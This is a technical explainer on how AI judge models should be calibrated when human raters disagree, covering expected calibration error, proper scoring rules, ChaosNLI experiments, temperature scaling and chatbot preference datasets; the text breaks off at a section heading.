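# Judge uncertainty and human disagreement: what a calibrated AI evaluator should predict

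## What a judge's probability can refer to when people disagree

An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models in place of a human rater. A developer gives it a question, one or two candidate answers and an instruction, such as "pick the more helpful answer", and the judge returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, distinguished pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, from single-answer grading, where it scores one answer. AI judges are faster and cheaper than human raters, and they don't need the reference text that older automatic metrics use to count overlapping words, which open-ended questions often lack. By 2026 they had become the default way to evaluate open-ended answers, according to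 *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026). Developers also use the verdicts to rank models before release and, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes, as a reward signal in training.

### Checking a judge against people

To evaluate a judge, researchers ask people to label some of the same items and count how often the judge's verdict matches the human label, called the gold label. The raters represent a larger population whose judgments the judge should reproduce.

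Zheng and colleagues had 58 raters, most of them graduate students, compare six chatbots' answers to 80 questions, which gave about 3,000 votes. They measured agreement as the chance that a randomly drawn judge and a randomly drawn rater give the same verdict on a random question. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

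A machine judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by picking the more popular answer, which takes no superhuman judgment. Suppose that on every item 70% of a pool of raters prefers answer A and 30% prefers answer B. Two raters drawn at random make the same choice 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 for both choosing A, plus 0.3 × 0.3 for both choosing B). A judge that always picks A agrees with a random rater 70% of the time.

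Models did worse in other tests. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items in total. For items with categories as labels, it measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4o averaged 0.28, with 0.84 on one test of instruction following and −0.24 on a set of safety ratings for conversations. Where a dataset had several ratings per item, typically three, the paper also estimated a human ceiling by comparing single raters with the combined label of all of them. The ceiling on those safety ratings was only 0.27, so individual raters did not agree much with the combined label either.

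### Voting disagreement away

Projects usually settle such splits by vote. They collect a few labels per item, keep the majority label (the one that most of the item's raters chose) and discard the rest. Some also drop the items on which raters agree least. Both habits assume that each item has one true label and that a rater who chooses another has made a mistake. In a 2022 position paper, *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, the computational linguist Barbara Plank argued that this assumption holds for questions like whether an image contains a bird but often fails for questions like whether a comment is toxic. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between raters, whether they come from an ambiguous item, subjective judgment or several answers being right at once. Plank counts attention slips as errors, not variation. Plank chose "variation" over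 "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all hold. Citing an earlier study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, Plank argued that removing this variation by vote damages every stage of the work, from the dataset through training to evaluation. As a first step, Plank recommended publishing each rater's labels, while granting that telling errors from real variation remains hard.

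*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes machine learning as still commonly treating all disagreement as noise. The paper breaks a rater's departure from the true label into the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies and passing causes such as fatigue, and it allows for tasks where each rater has a true label of their own. Voting cancels some errors if raters share one true label and occasionally make mistakes, but if they hold different and defensible views, voting only shows which view is more common.

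### Confidence, escalation and calibration

Most judges can attach a number to a verdict. A developer can read off the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label, ask the model to state its confidence, or run the judge many times and take the share of runs that gave the same answer. The simplest rule for using this number, given by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) in *Trust or Escalate*, is to accept the verdict if the confidence reaches a threshold and withhold it otherwise. Escalation means sending the withheld item to human raters, though many systems try a stronger AI judge first. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues sent 31% of 1,610 pairs from a very cheap judge to GPT-6, and the combined system was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of its fee.

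A confidence threshold is useful only if a judge is right about as often as its confidence implies. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right. Jung and colleagues showed the practical effect on a set of summaries, where they wanted 90% agreement with people. They accepted GPT-4's verdicts at 90% confidence and above, without correcting the confidence. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the accepted verdicts reached the target in 42% of cases.

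Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Real confidences are spread over many values, so to measure calibration one groups verdicts with similar confidence into bins and compares the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

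ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total number of verdicts. For example, suppose 200 verdicts fall into two bins of 100. In the first bin, the average confidence is 0.9 and 80 verdicts match the gold label, so the gap is 0.1. In the second, the average confidence is 0.6 and 60 verdicts match, so the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

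A low ECE does not by itself make a judge's confidence useful. A judge that is right on 70% of items and assigns 70% confidence to every verdict has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help decide which items to escalate because it is the same for all of them. ECE also depends on what counts as correct, which raters may disagree about.

### Proper scoring rules

Other measures score each forecast against each outcome without bins. Let p be the forecast probability that a rater chooses A, and let y be 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 if the rater chooses B. The Brier score is the squared error, (p − y)². The log score is −log p when the rater chooses A and −log(1 − p) when the rater chooses B. Lower is better for both.

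Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the expected score is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only the first term depends on the forecast. It vanishes when p equals q. With q at 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.25, and a forecast of 1 scores 0.30. The log score punishes overconfidence harder: the same forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 score 0.61 and 0.76, and a forecast of 1 has an infinite expected score, since 30% of raters will choose the label it ruled out. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, who use both scores as training rewards for judges, cut forecasts off at 0.001 and 0.999 for this reason.

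### Uncertainty from the raters and uncertainty in the judge

The exact forecast in this example still has a Brier score of 0.21. This remainder, q(1 − q), comes from disagreement among the raters, so improving the judge cannot remove it. Statisticians call it aleatoric uncertainty, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two people. One is about to flip a coin and cannot know whether it will land heads or tails. The other speaks no Swahili and does not know whether "kichwa" means head or tail. Both may put the odds at even, but only the second can find the answer by looking it up.

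For a judge, aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when it has the exact rater distribution, the share of the pool that would choose each label. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that distribution. Lail (2026) uses the terms this way in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* and concludes that "disagreement is not error". A forecast of an even split is correct if the pool does split evenly, but the same forecast is badly wrong if the judge makes it because the item is unfamiliar and 95% of the pool would choose A. Lail's method separates the two kinds of uncertainty with a formula that needs some existing human labels.

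*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes researchers for using "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean many different quantities. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part more data can reduce. It constructs a case in which no amount of ordinary data reduces the uncertainty but a single observation of a different type removes it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves call the line between the two kinds blurry, because new information about an item can resolve what had looked like chance. For example, a 70/30 split might come from two groups of raters who read the question differently, and a judge that knew which group a rater belonged to could predict that rater's answer. The distinction is therefore safest when the rater pool, the item and the information about it are held fixed. More labels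 then reduce the judge's uncertainty about the rater distribution without changing the distribution itself.

### Three targets for one number

Suppose a judge compares two answers and returns A with 70% beside it. That number can describe at least three things.

A judge's probability for A can mean the probability that A is the majority label. Most evaluations assume this target, since most datasets keep only the majority label.

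A judge's probability can be a forecast of the rater distribution, for example that 70% of the pool would choose A and 30% would choose B. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues define their target as the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers one answer to the other. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, want the forecast to match the rater distribution on each item. They measure the error with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A forecast of 90/10 for a pool that splits 70/30 has an error of 0.2. Baan and colleagues adopted this target after showing that a perfect forecaster of the rater distribution scores as miscalibrated against majority labels.

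The probability can also be the judge's chance of error, here a 30% chance that its verdict, A, differs from the gold label. People who set escalation thresholds usually want this number, but it is undefined until someone has chosen what counts as the gold label. If the gold label is one random rater's vote, the chance of a match is the share of the pool that would choose A. If it is a majority vote, the chance of a match is the probability that A wins. If the item is a sum and the gold label comes from a calculator, the chance of a match doesn't depend on the raters.

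Researchers often make this choice in passing. Zheng and colleagues counted agreement with random individuals. Jung and colleagues state in a footnote that when an item has several human labels, they use the most common one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats human evaluation as the ground truth and assumes, also in a footnote, that people do not disagree or that some protocol has already resolved their disagreements. Each choice is defensible, but a confidence of 70% that is accurate under one can be wrong under another.

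The rater distribution needs no such choice, but it can't be observed directly. If a pool splits 70/30 between A and B, a panel of three raters will be unanimous 37% of the time (34.3% for A and 2.7% for B), and the dataset will show no disagreement on the item. With 10 raters, the observed share for A has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and with 100 raters about 5.

### A pool that splits 70/30

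For the same pool, a judge that estimates the split exactly picks A and reports 70%. A project then checks this verdict against a gold label that comes from one rater, or from the majority of three, five or a hundred raters, all drawn independently from the pool.

If each rater independently chooses A with probability 0.7, the probability that A wins a majority vote depends on the number of raters. With one rater, it is 70%. With three, A wins if all three choose it (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which makes 78.4%. With five, the probabilities of five, four and three votes for A (0.168, 0.360 and 0.309) add up to 83.7%. With a hundred, A wins more than 99.99% of the time.

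| Gold label | Chance that verdict A matches | Gap to the reported 70% | Rule that escalates below 80%, if the judge reports its true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater | 70% | none | sends the item to people |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 8.4 points too low | sends the item to people |
| Majority of five | 83.7% | 13.7 points too low | keeps the verdict |
| Majority of a hundred | over 99.99% | 30 points too low | keeps the verdict |

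The judge, the item and the rater pool are the same in every row, and only the number of raters differs. If a dataset consisted entirely of such items, the judge's ECE would be zero against single raters, 0.084 against majorities of three, 0.137 against majorities of five and 0.30 against majorities of a hundred. Its accuracy would rise from 70% to nearly 100% even though its verdicts stayed the same. Someone who saw only the single-rater results might conclude that the judge was mediocre but well calibrated, while someone who saw only the results for majorities of a hundred might conclude that it was excellent but badly underconfident.

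In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet studied votes of this kind where one of two options is correct and each voter is somewhat more likely than not to choose it. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches 1. The same arithmetic applies to a pool of raters, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A larger panel is more likely to identify the more popular answer, but 30% of the pool still prefers B.

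The choice of gold label affects which items a project pays people to review, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose the judge is calibrated against whichever gold label the project uses, so that for the same item it reports 78.4% when the label is a majority of three raters and 83.7% when it is a majority of five. A project that escalates everything below 80% sends the item to people in the first case and accepts the verdict in the second. When the gold label comes from a single rater, this rule accepts a verdict only if at least 80% of the pool shares it. The required share falls to about 71% for a majority of three, 67% for a majority of five, and 55% for a majority of a hundred. A project that moves from three raters to five without changing its threshold therefore starts accepting some contested verdicts it would previously have escalated, perhaps without noticing.

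All of this assumes that the judge has the split right. Suppose that on a different item the pool is unanimous, but the judge cannot tell which answer it gives and, on the evidence, puts 70% on A. The judge again picks A and reports 70%. Because all the raters give the same answer, the chance of a match is 70% whether the gold label comes from one rater or a hundred, so the confidence is calibrated under every row of the table. An 80% rule sends this item to people whichever gold label the project chose, and rightly, because the first human label shows which answer the whole pool gives. On the item that splits 70/30, the first human label is B three times in ten, even though the judge had already picked the answer that most of the pool prefers.

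## Sentence pairs labelled by 100 people: confidence measured and fitted against majority votes

Most datasets have only a few labels per item, which makes a 70/30 split among annotators hard to observe, but ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built it by paying a much larger crowd to relabel sentence pairs that other researchers had already labelled. Researchers have since run an escalation test and a panel of nine AI judges on it, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses it in work on aligning language models with ambiguous labels.

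### The task and the raters

The task is natural language inference. A rater reads a sentence and then a statement, and decides whether the sentence makes the statement definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). If the sentence is "A guitarist is playing in a band", the statement "Some people are performing" is definitely correct.

The pairs come from two older datasets. For SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, people read photo captions and wrote three statements about each: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. MNLI, the Multi-Genre corpus, covers a wider range of spoken and written English. Researchers test models on each corpus's development set, which has about 10,000 pairs with five labels per pair. Nie and colleagues kept only the pairs whose majority label had received only three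 of the five votes, which left 1,514 from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI. They added 1,532 items from another task, in which raters choose the more likely of two explanations for how a short story ends, and collected 464,500 labels in all.

Projects often identify careless raters by how much they disagree with everyone else, which doesn't work when the goal is to measure disagreement. Nie and colleagues instead collected easy pairs on which more than 95% of 50 raters had chosen the same label. Applicants had to label five of these correctly before they could start, and 40% failed. The team then made about one in ten pairs an easy one, and blocked anyone whose accuracy on the easy pairs fell below 75% or who missed four in a row.

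The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. One caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five raters chose entailment, but of the 100 new raters, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. Other pairs stayed split, including one about whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety", for which 50 raters chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

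These rates are for the most contested pairs. The overturned labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MNLI one, though the team did not relabel the remaining pairs. Selecting pairs with narrow votes also picks up some whose original majority was an accident of which raters were drawn. If 93% of a pool would answer "neutral", five raters drawn from it give some other label a majority only about three times in a thousand, but a development set of 10,000 pairs can contain a few such cases, and selecting narrow votes makes them more likely to be included.

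The majority label from 100 raters can change when another 100 label the same pair. A group of 100 new raters relabelled 200 pairs from each dataset, and their majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. The shares of raters choosing each label changed much less. On SNLI, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.06 between the two groups and 0.22 between the raters and the best of nine text classifiers.

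Nie and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy on the majority label was a poor guide to how well it estimated the split among raters. RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy of the nine classifiers on both sets of pairs, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model, had the lowest. Yet DistilBERT came closest to the rater distribution as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows steeply when a model gives almost no probability to a label that people chose. On the MNLI pairs, giving each label a probability of one third did better on this measure than any of the nine.

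### A perfect forecaster with a poor ECE

In 2022 Baan and colleagues used the SNLI pairs to test the usual way of measuring calibration. They required that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts the rater distribution exactly on every item. They then built such a classifier, which they call the oracle, that reports the observed shares of the 100 labels. For the pair about the woman with headphones, it reports 93% neutral and 7% entailment.

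The oracle's top label is the majority label by construction, so its accuracy is 1.00 in every bin and its ECE is 1 minus its average confidence. The majority label won 75% of the votes on the average pair, so the oracle's ECE is 0.25. Baan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a text classifier from 2019, on SNLI, and it had an accuracy of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.14. By this measure, RoBERTa was better calibrated than the oracle. To bring its ECE to zero, the oracle would have to report 100% confidence on every pair, even one that the raters had split 56 to 44.

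Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, reproduced the effect in a simulation where the true probabilities are known. When Leznik used a threshold to turn each probability into a yes or no, as a majority vote does, a forecaster that reported the exact probabilities had an ECE of 0.115. The ECE was the same with 500 items as with 10,000, so a larger test set does not reduce it.

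The ECE calculation is correct here, but the oracle's 75% is a share of raters, so it shouldn't be checked against a majority label. Baan and colleagues chose the more drastic of two possible remedies and stopped using ECE on such data.

### Three replacement measures and temperature scaling

They proposed three measures that compare a classifier with the raters directly.

- **Distribution error (DistCE)** is the total variation distance between the forecast and the rater distribution on one item.
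- **Entropy error (EntCE)** is the entropy of the forecast minus the entropy of the rater distribution. It is negative when the classifier's forecast is more concentrated than the raters' votes. It ignores which label is which, so a forecast of 93% entailment and 7% neutral for the woman with headphones would have an entropy error of zero.
- **Ranking score (RankCS)** is the share of items on which the classifier puts all the labels in the same order as the raters do.

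Baan and colleagues used these to examine temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence that Guo and colleagues had popularised in 2017. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, before that step:

probability of label k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the forecast and one below 1 sharpens it. With two labels, a T of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1 and 90% confidence becomes 75%. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Developers normally pick the T with the best log score on held-out labelled items. Baan and colleagues instead picked the T with the lowest ECE on the test items themselves, which was 2.0, to see the best the method could do.

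| SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Mean size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but, on average, barely brought the forecasts closer to the distribution of the raters' votes. Fewer items had very large errors after scaling, but fewer also had almost none, because a single temperature flattens forecasts that were already right along with those that were too sharp. The average entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the forecasts went from being less spread out than the raters' votes to being more spread out.

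To judge how good a distribution error of 0.22 is, Baan and colleagues built two forecasters from human votes, each using 20 of the 100 votes on every pair. The total variation distance between the two forecasters' distributions of errors across items was only 0.02. RoBERTa's distribution was 0.50 away from theirs before scaling and 0.45 after.

### Whether the distance is a proper scoring rule

The distribution error proposed by Baan and colleagues is a proper scoring rule if the rater distribution is known exactly, because the error is zero only when the forecast equals that distribution. They list this as an advantage over ECE, but a scoring rule has to work on observed labels, and theirs is not proper when there are few of them.

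Take the 70/30 pool and collect one label per item. The observed distribution is then 100% A or 100% B, and the distance to a forecast of p for A is 1 − p in the first case and p in the second. The expected distance is

0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p

which keeps falling as p rises. The honest forecast of 70% has an expected distance of 0.42, and a forecast of 100% has 0.30. A developer who chose between judges on this basis would pick the overconfident one. The Brier score on the same labels is best at the honest 70%.

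The problem shrinks unevenly as labels are added. The expected absolute gap is smallest when the forecast equals the median of the shares one might observe. For this pool, the median share of A is 67% with three raters, 80% with five and 70% with a hundred. The distance therefore works roughly as Baan and colleagues intend on ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item, but with five labels per item it is smallest on average for a forecast ten points too high.

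Leznik makes a similar argument against ECE, concluding that it favours overconfident forecasts. If the probability of a positive label is 0.51, a forecast of 0.51 misses each individual label by 0.50 on average, while a forecast of 0.99 misses by 0.49. But ECE averages the labels in a bin before it takes the gap. Among 1,000 such items, about 510 labels are positive, so the forecast of 0.51 has a gap near zero and the forecast of 0.99 has a gap of 0.48. The objection applies to absolute gaps taken item by item, as in the distribution error when each item has one label, but not to binned ECE on labels from individual raters. Leznik's replacement keeps the bins and compares average confidence with the average rater share in each, so it is zero for the oracle.

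### ECE against a randomly drawn rater

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but change its labels. They draw one label per item at random from the rater distribution, compute ECE against the drawn labels, and average the result over 100 rounds. Confidence then means the chance that a randomly chosen rater would agree with the classifier. Baan and colleagues' oracle would have an ECE close to zero on this version, apart from sampling noise.

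Tao and colleagues first showed the difference on invented data with three labels and three clusters of points. In the two outer clusters, all raters agree. In the middle one, 70% choose one label and 30% another, so every point has the same majority label. They trained a small neural network on the majority labels and then fitted a temperature to more majority labels. This lowered ECE against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, which on its own would suggest that the correction had worked, but it raised ECE against drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

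Two other standard corrections gave similar results. The ECE was 9.70% after Platt scaling, which rescales and shifts the logits, and 9.65% after histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the observed accuracy in its bin. These values are all close to 10% because a classifier that matches the majority labels assigns nearly 100% confidence on the middle cluster, where only 70% of raters would agree with it. If the three clusters are equally large, that 30-point gap on a third of the data gives an ECE of 10%.

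### Why the fitted temperature comes out too low

If 70% of the pool prefers A on an item and the classifier puts 90% on A, the majority label is A. The log score, −log p, improves as the probability p on A approaches 1, so fitting to this item lowers the temperature T. Items the classifier gets wrong raise T, because a more confident wrong forecast scores worse. The fitted temperature is a compromise between the two effects.

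Against the rater distribution, the score for the same item is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. Lowering the confidence from 90% to 70% takes a temperature of about 2.6, the ratio of the log odds before and after (log 9 divided by log 7/3), so the item now raises the fitted T instead of lowering it. Tao and colleagues prove that fitting to majority labels gives a lower temperature than fitting to rater distributions if the classifier's confidence on contested items exceeds the share of raters who agree with it. In their experiments, an image classifier got a temperature of 2.03 from majority labels and 3.18 from rater distributions.

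They also prove that the remaining error grows with the disagreement among raters, if the classifier is about equally confident on contested and clear items. Their measurements on three combinations of dataset and classifier follow the same pattern. The errors were largest on ChaosNLI, where the temperature-scaled confidence differed from the raters' share by 19 to 25 points on average, depending on how contested the sentence pairs were.

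### Corrected calibrators, and why one label per item is enough

Tao and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and fit their corrections to the full distribution of rater labels instead of the majority vote. The simplest correction keeps temperature scaling and picks the T with the best log score against that distribution. A more flexible one, Dirichlet-Soft, multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix and adds a constant for each label, so it can also correct for pairs of labels that raters tend to confuse.

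Fitting a temperature does not require the full distribution of labels. The expected log score of a label drawn at random from the rater distribution equals the log score against the whole distribution. A single label gives a noisy estimate of that score, but the noise averages out over many items, and there is only one number to fit. On a set of 5,000 photographs, one label per image gave a temperature of 3.17, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over repeated draws, compared with 3.18 from all the labels, about 51 per image. ECE against drawn labels was 1.53% and 1.51%, respectively. About 250 images were enough for a stable result. The label has to come from one randomly chosen rater, because a majority label brings the bias back however many people voted.

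Tao and colleagues offer a method for projects that kept only majority labels, which estimates the amount of disagreement from the classifier's confidence. If the classifier gives the majority label an average probability of 80%, the method spreads the other 20% evenly over all labels and fits T to these softened targets.

They tested all of this on four benchmarks, with two classifiers on each. CIFAR-10H contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, ChaosNLI contains the sentence pairs, and ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain images of skin lesions. The table gives ECE against drawn labels, in percent.

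| Benchmark and classifier | Rater labels | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from one label per item | Dirichlet-Soft | Softened majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | human | 4.29 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | human | 4.48 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 2.37 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | human | 10.55 | 2.82 | 2.57 | 4.16 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | human | 11.63 | 3.20 | 3.19 | 2.65 |
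| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | synthetic | 18.72 | 10.09 | 8.35 | 9.34 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | synthetic | 17.04 | 7.47 | 6.32 | 15.49 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | synthetic | 22.25 | 5.07 | 3.94 | 5.05 |
| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | synthetic | 24.65 | 3.28 | 3.18 | 7.36 |

In all eight rows, fitting the temperature to one label per item came within 0.6 points of fitting it to the full distribution. More flexible methods did not help when fitted to majority labels. The matrix version had an ECE of 11.55% on ChaosNLI with RoBERTa, worse than plain temperature scaling. Softened majority labels worked well in most rows but badly on ISIC 2019 with ViT-S/16, where they gave a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68 from the rater distributions. The classifier there was less confident than the simulated disagreement justified, and the method cannot distinguish a classifier's uncertainty from disagreement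 among raters.

The results in the lower half of the table are weaker evidence because they rely on synthetic labels. No public release of these skin images includes several doctors' opinions on each one, so Tao and colleagues simulated nine raters for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. The simulated ISIC 2019 raters make errors at rates modelled on published agreement among dermatologists. Those rates depend only on the image's consensus diagnosis, so the raters are as likely to disagree about an obvious melanoma as about a borderline one. Tao and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute figures for these two benchmarks, but expect the ranking of the methods to hold.

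All eight models are classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, and none is an AI judge that compares open-ended answers. The reasoning about temperature still applies to a judge that gives a probability for each verdict, because a developer can divide its log odds by T. Under the same conditions, fitting T to majority votes will give too low a value. These experiments can't show how large the error is for judges.

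### Prediction sets in dermatology

An earlier study with real dermatologists, *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023), found the same bias in a classifier that returns a set of possible skin conditions instead of a single diagnosis. The method, conformal prediction, takes the probability that the classifier gave to the gold label on each calibration case and sets a threshold that a chosen share of these probabilities reach, here 73%. For a new patient, the set contains every condition whose probability reaches the threshold. If new cases resemble the calibration cases, the set will contain the gold label at least 73% of the time.

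The data covered 419 conditions, and several dermatologists had ranked the ones they thought plausible for each case. Stutz and colleagues turned the rankings into a share for each condition. When they calibrated on the top condition alone, the prediction sets contained that condition at the target rate, but the shares of the conditions in a set added up to only 62% on average. When they instead calibrated on ten labels per case drawn from the shares, that figure rose to 73%, and the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. A doctor may find the longer list less convenient, but the shorter one could omit a melanoma that some of the experts had listed.

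Drawing several labels per case makes the guarantee harder to prove, because labels for the same patient are not independent. Stutz and colleagues proved the full guarantee for one drawn label per case. For more than one, they proved only that the failure rate of the basic procedure at most doubles. Coverage in this example could therefore fall as low as 46%, although the coverage they measured stayed at 73%. They proved a guarantee just short of the full one for a second procedure, which sets aside some calibration cases to correct for the dependence. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) later proved the full guarantee for any number of labels by building the sets from a different test statistic.

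### Dropping ECE or changing its labels

Tao and colleagues' version of ECE has a large practical advantage over the distribution error. It needs only one label per item, provided the label comes from a single rater, while the distribution error needs dozens per item to be reliable. But ECE compares averages within a bin, so it can't check individual items, whatever labels it uses.

Suppose that half the items in a dataset split 90/10 for A, the other half split 50/50, and a judge reports 70% for A on all of them. A random rater picks A 70% of the time, so the judge's ECE against drawn labels is zero, although its forecast is 20 points off on every item. The Brier score penalizes these errors, even with one label per item. The judge's expected score is 0.21, compared with 0.17 for a forecaster that knew each split.

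One of Tao and colleagues' own methods replaces the confidence in the top label with a step function fitted to the raters' shares, so that all items on one step get the same confidence. In their tests on ChaosNLI with DeBERTa, it had the lowest ECE of any method, 2.15%, but its Brier score was 0.554, worse than the 0.549 of temperature scaling fitted to majority labels. They recommend the step function only to people whose sole aim is a low ECE.

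Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a classifier on ChaosNLI with different targets. Trained on majority labels, the classifier had an ECE of 0.036 against majority labels. Training on the rater distributions instead raised this ECE to 0.098 but lowered the KL divergence from the raters from 0.226 to 0.136. Kohli also tried label smoothing, which takes a fixed share of the probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all labels. The paper splits each classifier's Brier score into calibration error within bins and resolution, which is higher when items with different forecasts also have different rater shares.

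| Training target | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Correlation of the classifier's entropy with the raters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.033 | 0.160 | 0.49 |
| Majority labels, 30% smoothed | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.46 |
| Rater distributions | 0.005 | 0.171 | 0.64 |

Smoothing made the classifier less overconfident on average but no better at distinguishing contested pairs from clear ones. Temperature scaling has the same limitation because it also treats every item alike.

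Kohli's results also limit the finding that one label per item is enough. With three raters per item, training captured 81% of the possible improvement in KL divergence but only 51% of the possible improvement in correlation with the raters' entropy. With 20 raters, it captured 94% and 89%. One label per item can set a single temperature that shifts all forecasts together, but learning which items divide people took 20 or more labels on each of about 2,200 training pairs. Kohli kept the number of pairs fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether spending the same budget on single labels for many more pairs would have worked better.

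Majority labels remain the right reference for some projects. Tao and colleagues argue that losing calibration against them rarely matters, because the projects that need it are mostly those where raters agree. But if a project uses a panel's vote as its gold label and also sends contested items to that panel, its escalation threshold should be based on the judge's chance of matching the panel. A judge calibrated to single raters would usually report a lower probability.

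*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same four researchers who criticised ECE, gives another reason to be careful with either approach, because an even forecast may reflect a divided pool of raters or an unreliable model. They recommend using the model's probabilities only to predict the distribution of raters' labels and estimating the risk of error separately, for example with a second component trained to predict the model's mistakes.

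## Chatbot preference data: why raters disagree and how judges respond

Unlike ChaosNLI raters, who choose among three labels with written definitions, raters who compare two chatbot answers have to decide for themselves what makes one better, and they can reach opposite verdicts for many reasons. Developers train and test AI models on large collections of these comparisons, but most collections keep only one label per pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual labels behind two of these collections and studied the pairs on which raters disagreed.

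### Two datasets with every rater's label

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers, mostly to requests from real users. Two crowd workers and two experts compared each pair. The experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Raters could prefer either answer, slightly or clearly, or call a tie. About 26% of the labels are ties.

HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of answers, each scored by three to five raters. The raters saw both answers but scored the helpfulness of each separately, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a clear one.

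They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large differences more weight, was 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2.

HelpSteer2 left about 2,000 pairs with high disagreement out of its main release. Anyone who tests a judge on that release will therefore overestimate how often people agree about chatbot answers.

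### What the raters disagreed about

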